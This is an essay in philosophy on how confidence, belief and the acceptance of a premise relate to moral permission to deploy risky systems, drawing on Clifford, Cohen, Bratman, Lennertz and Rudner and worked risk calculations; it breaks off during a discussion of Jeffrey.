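# Belief, acceptance and action in high-stakes deployment decisions

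## From confidence in safety to permission to act

People who deploy a ship, a vaccine or a piece of software, putting it to use where its failure can harm people, usually rely on a judgement that it is safe. That judgement can conflate several things that philosophers distinguish: confidence that a proposition is true, belief in it, its use as a premise in planning, and moral permission to act on it when other people will suffer if it is false. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, covers confidence and belief. Decision theory covers choice under uncertainty, and the ethics of risk covers what people owe to those they endanger. A decision to deploy draws on all of these fields, and someone can reason well in one and still make mistakes in another.

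### Clifford's shipowner

The best-known case is in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), by the English mathematician W. K. Clifford. A shipowner is about to send an emigrant ship to sea. He knows that it is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs, and he worries that perhaps he should pay for a thorough overhaul. He then talks himself out of his doubts by telling himself that the ship has survived many voyages and storms, that Providence will protect families leaving to find a better life, and that it would be ungenerous to suspect the contractors. By the day of departure he sincerely believes that the ship is sound, but it sinks in mid-ocean and he collects the insurance.

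Clifford had survived a shipwreck himself, and his readers would have recognised the kind of shipowner he described. According to The Independent's review of Nicolette Jones's *The Plimsoll Sensation*, a book about the campaign against unsafe merchant ships, an owner who over-insured a vessel and her cargo could earn more from a wreck than from a completed voyage. Sailors who refused to board such ships could go to prison, and 1,628 of them did between 1870 and 1872.

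Clifford judges the owner guilty of the deaths. The owner's sincerity does not excuse him, since the evidence he had gave him "no right to believe" that the ship was sound. Instead of investigating patiently, he had stifled his doubts. Even if he could not think otherwise by the end, Clifford holds him responsible because he had knowingly and willingly worked himself into that state of mind.

Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship arrives safely and makes many safe voyages afterwards. This, he says, lessens the owner's guilt "not one jot". He argues that an action is right or wrong once and for all when someone does it, and that nothing that happens by chance afterwards can change that; the lucky owner has merely escaped discovery. He is guilty because of how he got his belief, whether or not it was true. Clifford draws the same moral from a story about agitators who, without examining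 the evidence, publicly accuse their neighbours of stealing children. They would be no less at fault if the charges turned out to be true. A reader can agree that the lucky owner did wrong and still think that the unlucky one is guiltier, since people drowned. Clifford rejects this, but supports his position only by claiming that luck cannot change the quality of an act.

He generalises from these cases to the principle that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". On a common reading, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010), the argument has two premises: people have an epistemic obligation to have sufficient evidence for their beliefs, and a moral obligation to meet their epistemic obligations. Nottelmann and Fessenbecker, in *Honesty and inquiry* (2020), dispute this emphasis on the principle,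 which they consider essentially a rhetorical flourish and a misleading guide to Clifford's position. The dispute matters little to the case of the ship, because one can condemn the owner on a much narrower principle, for example that people need strong evidence for beliefs on which they are about to stake other people's lives.

A more important objection is that the shipowner's belief may be a private matter and only sending the ship to sea was wrong. Tim Madigan, in Philosophy Now's *W K Clifford and The Ethics of Belief*, notes that many people on both sides of the debate over religion would rather judge actions than beliefs, and he compares English law, which requires both a blameworthy act and a blameworthy mind. Clifford anticipated the objection. He imagines an owner who is perfectly certain that his ship is sound but still feels bound to have her examined before he trusts so many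 lives to her. Clifford concedes that judging the action is right as far as it goes. Even a man who cannot shake off a belief can choose whether to act on it, so he has a duty to investigate however strong his conviction. Clifford adds that people who have not learned to control their thoughts and feelings need a plain rule about overt acts.

But Clifford denies that judging the act is enough, for two reasons. The first is that nobody who holds a strong belief on a question, or even wishes to hold one, can examine it as fairly and completely as someone who is really in doubt. An owner who has talked himself into certainty will therefore do a poor job of the inspection he has a duty to make. This is a psychological claim that experiments can test. If true, it supports using an outside surveyor at least as much as it supports criticising the owner's state of mind. Clifford's premise is also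 broader than his conclusion. It covers every strong belief, so it implies that an owner whose belief rests on excellent evidence would be a poor inspector too, but Clifford concludes only that a belief held without fair inquiry makes a man unfit for the task.

Clifford's other reason is that a belief with no influence on conduct is not really a belief. Even a belief that is not acted on at once is kept to guide future action, and it makes similar beliefs easier to adopt and weakens opposing ones. On this view, condemning an action already condemns the belief that prompted it. An owner who pays for a survey this year but keeps his ill-founded trust in old ships will carry that trust into his next decision. The argument is persuasive over a lifetime of decisions, but it does not show that a person cannot refrain from acting on a belief in a particular case, and Clifford has just conceded that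 he can.

Later in the essay, Clifford writes that in many cases people have a duty to act on probabilities even though their evidence does not justify belief, because acting and watching the results is how they get evidence that may justify belief later. So belief is neither sufficient nor necessary for permission to act. His remark does not settle who may be subjected to such trials.

### Belief, credence, acceptance and consent

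According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), to believe something is roughly to take it to be the case or regard it as true. This need not involve reflection. Many philosophers and psychologists hold that belief is a more or less involuntary response to perceived evidence. The shipowner, for example, could not simply decide to think the ship sound, so he had to dwell on her past voyages and push his doubts out of his mind.

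Credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). An older tradition defined it by bets. On that view, someone has a credence of 0.75 that a restaurant is open if they would pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. Elizabeth Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, describes how epistemologists have moved away from this definition. One counterexample is a Zen monk who is sure which mountain stands across the valley but has no preferences, and so no inclination to bet on it. Many epistemologists now treat credence as something close to the everyday attitude of confidence.

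A person can have high credence in a claim without believing it. Someone with a ticket in a fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose, yet regard the matter as open and not believe that it will lose. The same person may firmly believe that her son is at school, though she is much less confident of it. Philosophers who hold that belief is just credence above some threshold disagree about where the threshold lies. In the versions Jackson lists, it is 1, a fixed point below 1, a vague point, or a point that moves with the context or the stakes. Other philosophers hold that belief and credence are separate attitudes and that neither reduces to the other.

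Justified confidence is a high credence, or a belief, that the person's evidence supports. How much evidence is enough may depend on what the belief will lead to. A moderate follower of Clifford can demand very strong evidence from a military pilot identifying a target in a residential area or a health official judging a drug trial, and much less from someone who thinks there is still milk in the fridge.

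Acceptance means choosing to use a proposition as a premise in deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, L. Jonathan Cohen contrasted a passive feeling of belief with an active policy of acceptance, and asked which of the two a jury should declare in its verdict. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Michael Bratman (1992) argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another. In his example, a climber believes that a ladder is stable but does not accept that it is until she has checked, because so much depends on it. Clifford's shipowner is in the same position if he is certain the ship is safe but wants it examined anyway, except that the danger is to other people.

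Risk imposition is acting in a way that exposes someone else to a chance of harm. It can be wrong even when no harm follows. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes a man who plays Russian roulette on someone who is asleep. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never learns what happened, yet it seems plain that the man wronged the sleeper. The case resembles Clifford's ship that arrives safely, but the man with the revolver may judge the odds with perfect accuracy, so the wrong cannot lie in how he formed his beliefs.

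Consent is informed and voluntary agreement by the person exposed to the risk. Clifford's emigrants chose to sail, but they did not consent in this sense because nobody had told them of the owner's doubts. A sailor who boarded an unsound ship to avoid prison may have known the danger, but he did not consent either, because his agreement was not voluntary.

### The firm and the million

Suppose a firm wants to deploy a system that will affect a million people. It is 99.9% confident that the system has no lethal defect, and its evidence justifies that confidence. If the system does have the defect, each of the million faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from it. If it doesn't, the system kills nobody. The firm has not asked any of these people. Unlike the self-deceived shipowner, it has inquired patiently and stifled no doubts, so an objection to deployment has to rest on something other than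 how it formed its belief.

The probability of a defect is 1 − 0.999 = 0.001. The risk of death to any one person is the probability of a defect multiplied by the probability of death if there is one:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million.

The expected number of deaths, that is, the average weighted by probability, is the population multiplied by the individual risk:

1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1.

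The firm is taking a 0.1% chance of about 1,000 deaths, so one death is an unlikely outcome even though it is the expected number. There is a 99.9% chance that there is no defect and nobody dies. If there is a defect, the average toll is 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000, and the actual toll will nearly always fall between 900 and 1,100 if the deaths are independent of one another.

A given person's chance of dying from the defect is in fact 1 in 1,000 if the system has it and zero if it doesn't. The individual risk of one in a million is the average of these two figures, weighted by the firm's credence, so it is only as reliable as that credence. If the evidence supported only 99% confidence, the individual risk would be 1 in 100,000, with ten expected deaths and a 1% chance of about 1,000.

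Smith discusses a case, originally McCarthy's, in which a man secretly dumps a toxic chemical in a river, giving each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance of exposure to a harmful quantity. Each person's risk is the same as in the firm's case, but here the risks are independent, whereas in the firm's case they all depend on a single defect. The chance that the chemical harms at least one person is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63% (Smith gives roughly 64%).

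| | The firm's system | Smith's river |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected number harmed | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that anyone comes to harm | about 0.1% | about 63% |
| Number harmed, if anyone is | about 1,000 | usually one or two |

Philosophers call a judgement *ex ante* if it is based on people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, and *ex post* if it is based on what finally happens to them. If the harm is equally serious in both cases, each person's prospects are the same ex ante. The cases differ ex post because the river will probably hurt somebody, while the firm will almost certainly hurt nobody but has a small chance of killing a thousand people.

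### Five claims and the gaps between them

The reasoning that would carry the firm from its evidence to deployment consists of five claims:

1. The evidence supports high confidence that the system is safe.
2. So the firm may believe that the system is safe.
3. So the firm may take the system's safety as a premise in its planning.
4. So deploying the system is reasonable for the firm.
5. So deploying it is permissible towards the people exposed.

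The step from confidence in safety to permission to act sounds smooth partly because the standard changes along the way. Permission to believe depends on evidence and truth. Whether acting is reasonable for the firm depends on its aims, and whether it is permissible towards other people depends on what the firm owes them.

The claim about the evidence is already open to challenge. Some critics doubt that tests and models can establish a chance of failure as low as 1 in 1,000, because the models themselves may contain mistakes. A real firm would have to deal with this difficulty, which the example leaves out.

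The lottery case casts doubt on the step from confidence to belief. The firm is as confident in its system as someone with one ticket in a thousand is that the ticket will lose, and it is not obvious that such a person believes it will lose. Defenders of moral encroachment object to the same step for a different reason. They hold that the moral cost of an error raises the evidence needed to justify a belief or acceptance, so 99.9% confidence might be enough for a low-stakes claim about the milk but not for a claim on which a thousand lives depend.

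Theorists of acceptance object to the move from belief to premise, since the climber's belief in the ladder did not oblige her to rely on it. Philosophers of science have a related concern about inductive risk, which is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, together with the consequences of that error. The move is dangerous in the firm's case because once the planners treat safety as given, they leave the remaining 0.1% and the thousand deaths out of their calculations.

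Many decision theorists would go straight from the credence of 0.999 to a choice by weighing each outcome by its probability, without needing a belief or a premise that the system is safe. Clifford's remark about acting on probabilities suggests the same approach. On this view, the inference from "the system is safe" to "deploying it is reasonable" leaves out how much good the system will do and how bad a failure would be, both of which the firm needs to know. A firm could be 99.9% confident in the safety of both a vaccine that prevents fifty deaths and a game that prevents none.

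A decision that is reasonable for the firm may still not be permissible towards the million people it puts at risk. A utilitarian, who adds up everyone's gains and losses, needs little further argument to show that it is permissible, provided that the firm has counted other people's losses as fully as its own. The difficulty, as the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out, is that this calculation makes no moral distinction between taking a risk oneself for some advantage and exposing someone else to the same risk for the same purpose. People who believe in a right against risk imposition do make that distinction. If the right covers every risk, however small, the firm infringes it a million times and must show that its reasons are strong enough to justify doing so. If the right covers only high risks, a risk of one in a million may fall below the threshold, in which case nobody can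 complain that this right has been infringed, even though a thousand people may die.

Others appeal to consent. Suppose the firm explained the figures to all million people and every one freely agreed. The probability of a defect and the expected number of deaths would stay the same, but the case that the firm wrongs them would be much weaker. More evidence of safety could also weaken that case by reducing the risk, but it would not give the firm their consent.

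## Accepting a premise without believing it

In arguing for deployment, the firm moves from believing that its system is safe to accepting its safety as a premise in planning. L. Jonathan Cohen (in a 1989 article and *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, 1992) and Michael Bratman (in a 1992 paper) argued that belief and acceptance are different attitudes and that a reasonable person can have either without the other. If they are right, a firm may believe its system is safe but decline to use that as a premise in planning, or use it as a premise while doubting it.

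### Cohen's policies and Bratman's plans

For Cohen, someone who believes that a ship is sound is disposed normally to feel that it is true whenever she considers the question. *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting* (Engel, 1998) quotes Cohen's definition of accepting something as "to have or to adopt a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it. Someone who accepts that the ship is sound uses this as a premise, perhaps tacitly, in deciding what to think and what to do in a particular context. Cohen allows that believing something is often a reason for accepting it, but it may not be the best reason or a sufficient one.

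Cohen used the distinction to explain self-deception. He says that a self-deceiver believes the unwelcome proposition and accepts its opposite, whereas the usual description is that he believes both. If Cohen's description is true of Clifford's shipowner, the owner still believed that his ship was unsound but adopted a policy of reasoning as though it were sound. This conflicts with Clifford's description, since Clifford insists that the owner sincerely believed in the ship. Cohen's description makes the owner easier to blame, because a person can drop a policy at will.

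Bratman approached the subject through a theory of planning. People have limited time and attention, and they need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves, so they settle on partial plans and fill in the details as they go. These plans set problems for later deliberation to solve and rule out options inconsistent with them. When a planner deliberates, she takes some things for granted, and by default these are the things she believes. She may have practical reasons to add something she does not believe or, like the climber with her ladder, to leave out something she does. Bratman distinguishes this from mere supposition and pretence because a person who accepts something is prepared to act on it, whereas she can imagine many things she would never act on.

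Cohen and Bratman differ over what happens when somebody simply acts on a belief. Alston points out in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* that Cohen treats using a proposition as a premise as part of acceptance, not belief. On Cohen's view, then, anyone who reasons from "the system is safe" has already accepted it and is answerable for the policy of relying on it. On Bratman's account, a convinced developer will plan on the system's safety unless something prompts her to set the belief aside. Alston agrees with Bratman. He thinks a firm believer has no reason to accept what she believes as well, because a tendency to reason from a proposition is part of believing it. If so, a confident developer may never make a decision about her premises that anyone else could review, unless a procedure requires her to write them down and defend them.

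### Five points of comparison

| | Belief | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary control | Not normally under direct control | A person can adopt or withhold it |
| Context | The same across contexts at a given time | Can reasonably differ between contexts |
| Evidence | Aims at truth and responds to evidence | Can also respond to practical reasons |
| Degrees | Comes in degrees | All or nothing |
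| Deduction | People need not believe all that their beliefs entail | People must accept what they see to follow from what they accept |

To illustrate that we cannot control what we believe, Engel says he could not believe his trousers were on fire even for a large sum of money. But our control over what we accept is also limited. Alston imagines the captain of a defence in American football who has to guess the opposing quarterback's next play. The captain can accept that the fullback will charge into the middle of the line, which seems most likely, without feeling sure of it, but he could not accept that the quarterback will turn round and run the wrong way.

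Engel says it would be absurd to believe on Wednesdays that Hong Kong is noisy and on Sundays that it isn't, unless the evidence differed between the two days. But acceptance can reasonably vary in this way, because the purposes it serves vary.

Cohen holds that belief comes in degrees, whereas a proposition is either among a person's premises or not. He adds that a proposition can be more or less worthy of acceptance, so the firm's remaining doubt can affect whether it accepts that the system is safe.

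Cohen and Bratman seem to contradict each other on deduction. Cohen holds acceptance to a stricter logical standard than belief. Bratman holds that a person's beliefs should fit together into one consistent view (an ideal of agglomeration), but that what she accepts in different contexts need not. The two claims are compatible if Cohen's covers premises within one context and Bratman's covers premises across several.

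Cohen's rule creates a difficulty for safety work. Suppose that a system has 1,000 parts, that its engineers have a justified credence of 0.999 in the soundness of each, and that the parts fail independently. Their credence that every part is sound should be

0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37.

If they accept that each part is sound, they must also accept, in the same context, that all the parts are sound, which is more likely false than true. If they had worked with credences, a thousand small doubts would have added up to a large one, but they lost sight of those doubts when they turned each judgement into a premise.

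Philosophers also use "acceptance" in other senses. For Bas van Fraassen, a scientist can accept a theory as empirically adequate, roughly as fitting everything observable, without believing that it is true. Robert Stalnaker was interested in propositions that people know to be false but accept because they simplify an inquiry without affecting its answer, as when someone uses Newton's laws to work out where a projectile will land. There is a separate debate about accepting scientific hypotheses and the consequences of error. Engineers speak of accepting a risk when they mean tolerating it. This is nearly the opposite of accepting in Cohen's sense that a system is safe, because a firm that does so has stopped taking the risk into account.

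### The lawyer, the builder and the gun

Cohen's best-known example is a lawyer who believes his client is guilty but accepts, for the purpose of pleading before a jury, that the client is innocent. He looks for alternative explanations of the evidence and builds his case around them. When he privately advises the client on whether to take a plea bargain, he may reason from the premise that the client is guilty without being irrational. The example shows that a person can accept a premise they believe is false, but it is a poor model for deployment. In court, a prosecutor argues the other side and the jury decides, whereas a developer who accepts that a system is safe may have no opponent, and her acceptance may determine whether it is deployed.

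Bratman gives the example of someone planning to build a house who is not sure she can afford the whole job. Her subcontractors give her price ranges. Suppose that five of them each quote between £3,000 and £4,000. She expects to pay about £17,500, but she plans on £20,000, the top of every range, because too high a figure would leave her with spare money, while too low a figure could leave her with half a house. If she were betting on the final cost, with a prize for the nearest guess, she would say £17,500, because an error in either direction would be equally bad. Her evidence and her belief about the likely cost are the same in both cases, but the consequences of error are different.

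The same imbalance appears in an example from the philosopher Keith Frankish, cited in *Cognitive attitudes and values in science* (McKaughan and Elliott, 2015). A man believes that the gun in his desk drawer is unloaded. Someone offers him a small sum to point it at the head of a person he loves and pull the trigger. He may reasonably refuse to rely on the proposition that the gun is unloaded, even though he still believes it and has learned nothing new about the gun.

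McKaughan and Elliott add that a person can accept that a gun is loaded without believing it. This goes further than refusing to rely on the gun being unloaded, which leaves the question open. Someone who treats the gun as loaded will lock it away and keep his finger off the trigger. Similarly, a firm that puts the chance of a lethal defect at 0.1% can either use that figure in its calculations or plan its recall procedure on the premise that there is a defect.

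In these two examples the practical reasons favour caution, but they can also favour boldness, as when a rescue team keeps searching for miners after a collapse. McKaughan and Elliott suggest that the team may accept a proposition as a basis for action without having good reason to believe it. The obvious proposition would be that some miners are still alive. If the team is wrong, it has wasted its effort and perhaps endangered its own members, but if it gives up too soon, people it could have saved may die.

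### What a jury's verdict states

*Should a Jury Say What It Believes or What It Accepts?* (Cohen, 1991) applies the distinction to the courtroom. Ferrer Beltrán (2006) notes that writers on legal procedure often refer to the conviction, belief or certainty of the judge or juror. But a juror has little control over what she believes. She may have read about the defendant's past in a newspaper, or heard testimony that the judge then told her to disregard. She cannot stop believing it on instruction, but she can leave it out of the premises from which she reaches her verdict. If the verdict states what she accepts, the court can hold her responsible for following its instructions.

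It would be alarming, though, if a jury could accept a defendant's guilt as freely as a lawyer accepts a client's innocence. Several philosophers of law therefore hold that a conviction requires justified belief. In *Should We Be Convicting People We Don't Believe to Be Guilty?*, Ho (2025) proposes a version in which the judge decides whether one would be justified in believing the accused guilty, given the evidence before the court and the legal rules for reasoning about it. On this view, the verdict does not depend on the judge's own state of mind, so a judge who is privately convinced of guilt should still acquit after finding that this evidence would not justify belief.

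Ho recognises an exception, where a legal presumption can compel a court to convict even when it finds that one would not be justified in believing the accused guilty. His example is drug trafficking, an offence that requires that the accused possessed a controlled drug, knew what it was and meant to traffic in it. When the presumption compels a conviction, the court, in Cohen's terms, accepts his guilt on grounds other than the evidence. Ho thinks this detracts from the rule of law, because the proper reason to convict someone of an offence is that he committed it, and the court's reason falls short of that.

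A release committee could adopt Ho's test. Its members would ask what the submitted evidence would justify someone in believing about the system, setting aside their own enthusiasm and anything they had heard informally. The test would not specify how strong the evidence has to be, but it would keep their assessment of the evidence separate from their desire to proceed.

### Accepting a probability

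So far the accepted premise has been that something is simply so. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, suggests that one can also accept a probability. His starting point is a problem for people whose evidence is too vague to support a precise credence. Someone may be able to say only that the chance of rain tomorrow is between 10% and 80%. A stranger offers her two bets in quick succession:

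- Bet A: she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not.

Taking both bets guarantees her $5. But if she can use any figure in her range for each bet, she may turn both down. At 80%, Bet A is worth 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 15 = −$5. At 10%, Bet B is worth 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × (−10) = −$7.50. Adam Elga, who posed the problem, argued that refusing both is irrational and that no plausible rule for acting on imprecise credences can avoid such results.

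Sarah Moss replied that a person in this position has to identify with one precise credence when she acts, and that she cannot normally switch instantly from one to another. Lennertz argues that identifying with a credence of 10% is accepting, in Bratman's sense, that the probability is 10%. The woman's credence remains as vague as before, because she has no new evidence, but she uses 10% to decide. If she moved back and forth between 10% and 80% from one bet to the next, her acceptances would change too often to guide her. Lennertz considers such switching irrational even if she could manage it.

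He thinks it is usually irrational to accept a probability outside the range of one's credence, but he allows exceptions. For example, a hiker whose weather models give a chance of rain between 51.073% and 54.924% may accept 50% to simplify the calculation, as long as this makes no significant difference to her decision about whether to take an umbrella.

Risk figures for planning often have this character. Suppose that the firm's evidence does not really support a precise credence of 0.001 that its system has a lethal defect, only a range from 0.0005 to 0.01. If there is a defect, each of the million people affected still faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, so for an accepted probability *p* the expected number of deaths is

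1,000,000 × *p* × 0.001 = 1,000*p*.

The number of deaths the system is expected to cause varies from 0.5 to 10 across the range of *p*. Suppose it will also prevent four deaths. If the firm accepts 0.001, it expects to save three lives on balance, and if it accepts 0.01, it expects to lose six. Expected deaths caused and prevented are equal at *p* = 0.004, well inside the range, so whoever chooses the planning figure has in effect chosen whether to deploy. The evidence does not establish 0.001 as the right choice, and a reader who sees it in a report may mistake it for a measurement.

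The firm may have good reason to use different figures for different purposes, as the builder does with her budget and her bet. It could plan emergency capacity on 0.01 and give its insurer a central estimate. But if it accepts 0.001 when seeking approval and 0.01 when asking the government to limit its liability, it is choosing each figure for its own advantage. Lennertz's rule against fickleness might not prohibit this, since the two decisions could be months apart.

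Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, would object to accepting a probability without believing it. As McKaughan and Elliott describe the objection in their account of Daniel Steel's work, an accepted probability is redundant if it matches the person's degree of belief and deceptive if it differs. Steel answers that degrees of belief are often vague, and that people can recognise some of their own as unreasonable. For example, someone with a phobia of flying might rightly plan on the published accident rate instead of her own sense of the danger. This is a good answer for the passenger, who has a better figure to adopt, but it helps the firm less because the firm has only a range.

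### Believing a system safe and not relying on it

If acceptance is separate from belief, a developer can decline to take her system's safety for granted without doubting it. She can say that she believes it is safe and that her evidence justifies the belief, and still insist on an emergency shut-off and a slow release. Colleagues who ask what new evidence has worried her have misunderstood her, like someone who asks the man with the gun why he thinks it is loaded. She may also take the system's safety for granted in one context and not in another. She can reasonably do so when she books a venue for the launch, where a mistake would cost a deposit, but not when she decides whether to install the shut-off.

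People can also accept a premise that they do not believe. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of only 0.9 that the system has no lethal defect, and the firm has promised to release it on Friday. The managers do not believe the system is safe, but they agree to proceed on the basis that it is. If a defect would again give each of 1,000,000 people a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 100. Cohen's definition allows this to count as acceptance, and the deadline is, in Bratman's terms, a practical pressure.

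The managers might compare themselves to Kant's example of a physician, which Engel discusses. The patient is in danger, and the physician has to do something without knowing the disease. He judges from the symptoms that it is phthisis (tuberculosis) and treats it as such, while admitting that another doctor might come nearer the truth. But delay endangers the physician's patient, who also bears the risk of a wrong diagnosis. The managers could avoid the danger to the public by waiting, and the delay would mostly hurt the firm.

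Alston adds that someone who is unsure of a proposition always has an alternative to accepting it. The football captain has to line up his players somehow, but he can adopt a working hypothesis for that one play without taking a stand on whether it is true. The managers could likewise treat the system's safety as a working hypothesis for another week of tests. Releasing the system to the public on that basis would be harder to defend, because someone who adopts a working hypothesis is still prepared to find it false.

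### Whether acceptance explains anything

Decision theorists who derive choices directly from credences doubt that acceptance is needed. According to Engel, Patrick Maher argued that belief in the sense of accepting a proposition is irrelevant to rational action. The man with the gun can have a credence of 0.9999 that it is unloaded and still refuse, since a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone he loves outweighs a small sum of money. This explains his refusal without adding that he declined to accept a premise. If "he accepts that it is loaded" means only that he acts as if it were, the acceptance cannot explain the action.

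Defenders of qualitative attitudes reply that nobody could carry out such calculations for every decision, because the number of combinations would soon become unmanageable. People therefore have to reason from things they simply take to be so. This shows that they need premises, but those premises might be beliefs. Muñoz (2017) describes a familiar requirement that one must believe whatever one takes for granted in reasoning about what to do. The lawyer and the builder are counterexamples to this requirement if they reason as Cohen and Bratman say.

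If acceptance is a policy of reasoning, the concept is not empty, because such a policy affects more than one action. Two hikers may both carry umbrellas, one because she accepts that it will rain and the other because she puts the chance at 40% and hates getting wet. The first will also leave her sunglasses behind and cancel her picnic, while the second may not. Similarly, planners who have accepted that a system is safe will tend to omit the alarm, the recall budget and staff training, since none of these has any use if the premise is true. Their acceptance explains these omissions without justifying them, whereas an observer who knew only their credence of 0.999 would not predict them.

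Alston's distinction between acceptance and acting "as if" is less helpful. He says that accepting something means regarding it as true, not just using it for a limited purpose. This fits his main example, the Christian who commits herself to doctrines she does not feel sure of, but it fits the lawyer poorly, since he regards his client as guilty and needs the opposite premise only in court.

### Whether acceptance rests on belief

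Engel concedes most of the contrasts between belief and acceptance but denies that the two are independent. He argues that belief is necessary for acceptance, even if not sufficient, in the cases of Kant's physician and of a man who takes an umbrella because he thinks rain likely. The man would not accept that it will rain if he did not believe it to some degree. Accepting it on a clear autumn day, against every forecast, would be strange and somewhat irrational. Engel recalls the story that Schopenhauer always sat near the door in case of fire, which may have been prudence but looks more like mania. He says the lawyer has to accept his client's innocence precisely because he believes the client guilty, so the belief is among the causes of the acceptance. Engel concludes that acceptance is a kind of belief and depends on it, and in *Is acceptance independent from belief?* he rejects Cohen's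 view outright.

The cases do not support so strong a conclusion. Fear of a dog usually rests on a belief that it may bite, but fear is not a kind of belief. If the lawyer's acceptance rests on any belief, it is a belief in the opposite of what he accepts. He probably does not need even that belief, because a lawyer with no opinion about his client's guilt would plead the same way.

Engel has a better argument about the house, taken from D. S. Clarke. Clarke says the builder accepts roughly that the house is likely to cost less than £20,000, not that it will cost £20,000, and that she also believes what she accepts. But when she works out whether she can afford the project, she subtracts £20,000 from her savings, and she cannot subtract a probability. She seems to have both a belief about how likely the figure is to be high enough and a policy of using it.

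Engel is still right that someone who accepts a proposition without believing it needs other beliefs to make this sensible. The builder, for example, believes that running out of money would be worse than having some left over. A developer who accepts that a system is safe, without believing it, needs well-founded beliefs about what will happen if it is not, such as how soon anyone would notice and whether the harm could be undone. Evidence therefore constrains acceptance even when it does not settle whether the accepted proposition is true. The managers who wanted to release on Friday would need evidence that a mistake would be tolerable, and with a hundred expected deaths they are unlikely to find it.

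### Whose practical reasons count

If practical reasons bear on acceptance, we need a way to determine which ones do. Lennertz defends a general rule that it is permissible to act in accordance with what one rationally accepts and impermissible to act otherwise. He is concerned with rationality, and in most of his cases the person deciding also bears the consequences, such as getting wet or losing a bet. He cites Facundo Alonso's view that reliance, Alonso's name for acceptance, aims at guidance that is sensible from the standpoint of the relevant ends and values. Those are plainly the builder's own in her case, but the rule does not specify whose ends are relevant when a firm's decision affects a million people.

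McKaughan and Elliott say that a person's values and tolerance for risk legitimately contribute to the decision whether to accept that the gun is unloaded. This sounds right in their example because the man loves the person he would be aiming at. If the target were instead a sleeping stranger he cared nothing about, the small sum might, by his own values, be worth a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and it would become reasonable for him to take it for granted that the gun is unloaded. Most people would say that he shouldn't, and his tolerance for risk is irrelevant because the stranger bears the risk.

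One response is to include the stranger's interests in the norm for acceptance. Renée Bolinger does this by arguing that the moral seriousness of a mistake limits what a person may take for granted. The man's acceptance is then unreasonable, whatever he cares about. Another response is to judge his acceptance by his own ends but deny that rational acceptance gives him permission to act. The first response allows criticism of the reasoning as well as the act, which matters in organisations where the people who settle the premises are not the ones who act on them. It also fits committees, which can accept a proposition that no member believes. Both responses may require individuals to keep what they believe out of their reasoning. Whether they can do so reliably is a psychological question, on which Laura Soter has proposed an account.

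Under either response, practical reasons may sometimes make people less cautious on behalf of others. The rescue team lets urgency lower its standard of evidence, and so may a health service that uses a promising drug in an epidemic. In both cases, the people whom a mistake would hurt are among those who stand to gain from the bolder premise, or else the rescuers bear the danger themselves. The managers with a Friday deadline can claim neither. They accept that the system is safe because the firm would lose out if it were late, and the people exposed to the defect do not share that reason unless they also need the system by Friday.

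## Weighing probability against the cost of error

Decades before Cohen and Bratman wrote about acceptance, the philosopher of science Richard Rudner argued that nobody can accept a hypothesis without judging how bad it would be to be wrong. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. He thought they should supply probabilities, and whoever has to act should choose the act with the highest expected value. On either view, whether 99.9% confidence that a system is safe is enough to deploy it depends on what is at stake. Rudner and Jeffrey disagree about who should weigh the stakes, and about whether anyone has to take the system's safety as a premise before deploying it.

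### Rudner on strong enough evidence

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how ethically serious a mistake would be. We would want high confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, and much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner concludes that scientists make ethical judgements in doing science, and not only in choosing what to study.

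Rudner's most striking example is the atomic bomb. He wants to know what probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists required before the first detonation, why they thought it high enough, and whether anyone had considered the problem in this form. He thinks that scientists who ignore such value judgements still make them, but haphazardly. He therefore thinks objectivity requires scientists to state which value judgements they are making.

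Philosophers now call this the problem of inductive risk, a term that *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) traces to Carl Hempel. Rudner's point applies when the firm moves from being confident that its system is safe to using the system's safety as a premise in its argument for deployment. The firm may do this only if its evidence is strong enough, given that a thousand people may die if it is wrong.

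### Jeffrey's vaccine, bearings and monkeys

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agrees that the cost of error matters, but draws the opposite conclusion about acceptance. Suppose tests on samples make it equally probable that a whole lot of polio vaccine is free of active virus and that all the ball bearings in a lot for roller skates are good. If this probability is only just high enough for us to accept the bearings, we should reject the vaccine, because a mistake about the vaccine would be much worse.

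The argument so far is Rudner's. But Jeffrey points out that we can't tell from the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" what the vaccine is for. We assume it is for children, but it might be for pet monkeys, and evidence that is good enough for the monkeys might not be good enough for the children. So being wrong about a hypothesis has no consequences to weigh until somebody proposes to act on it.

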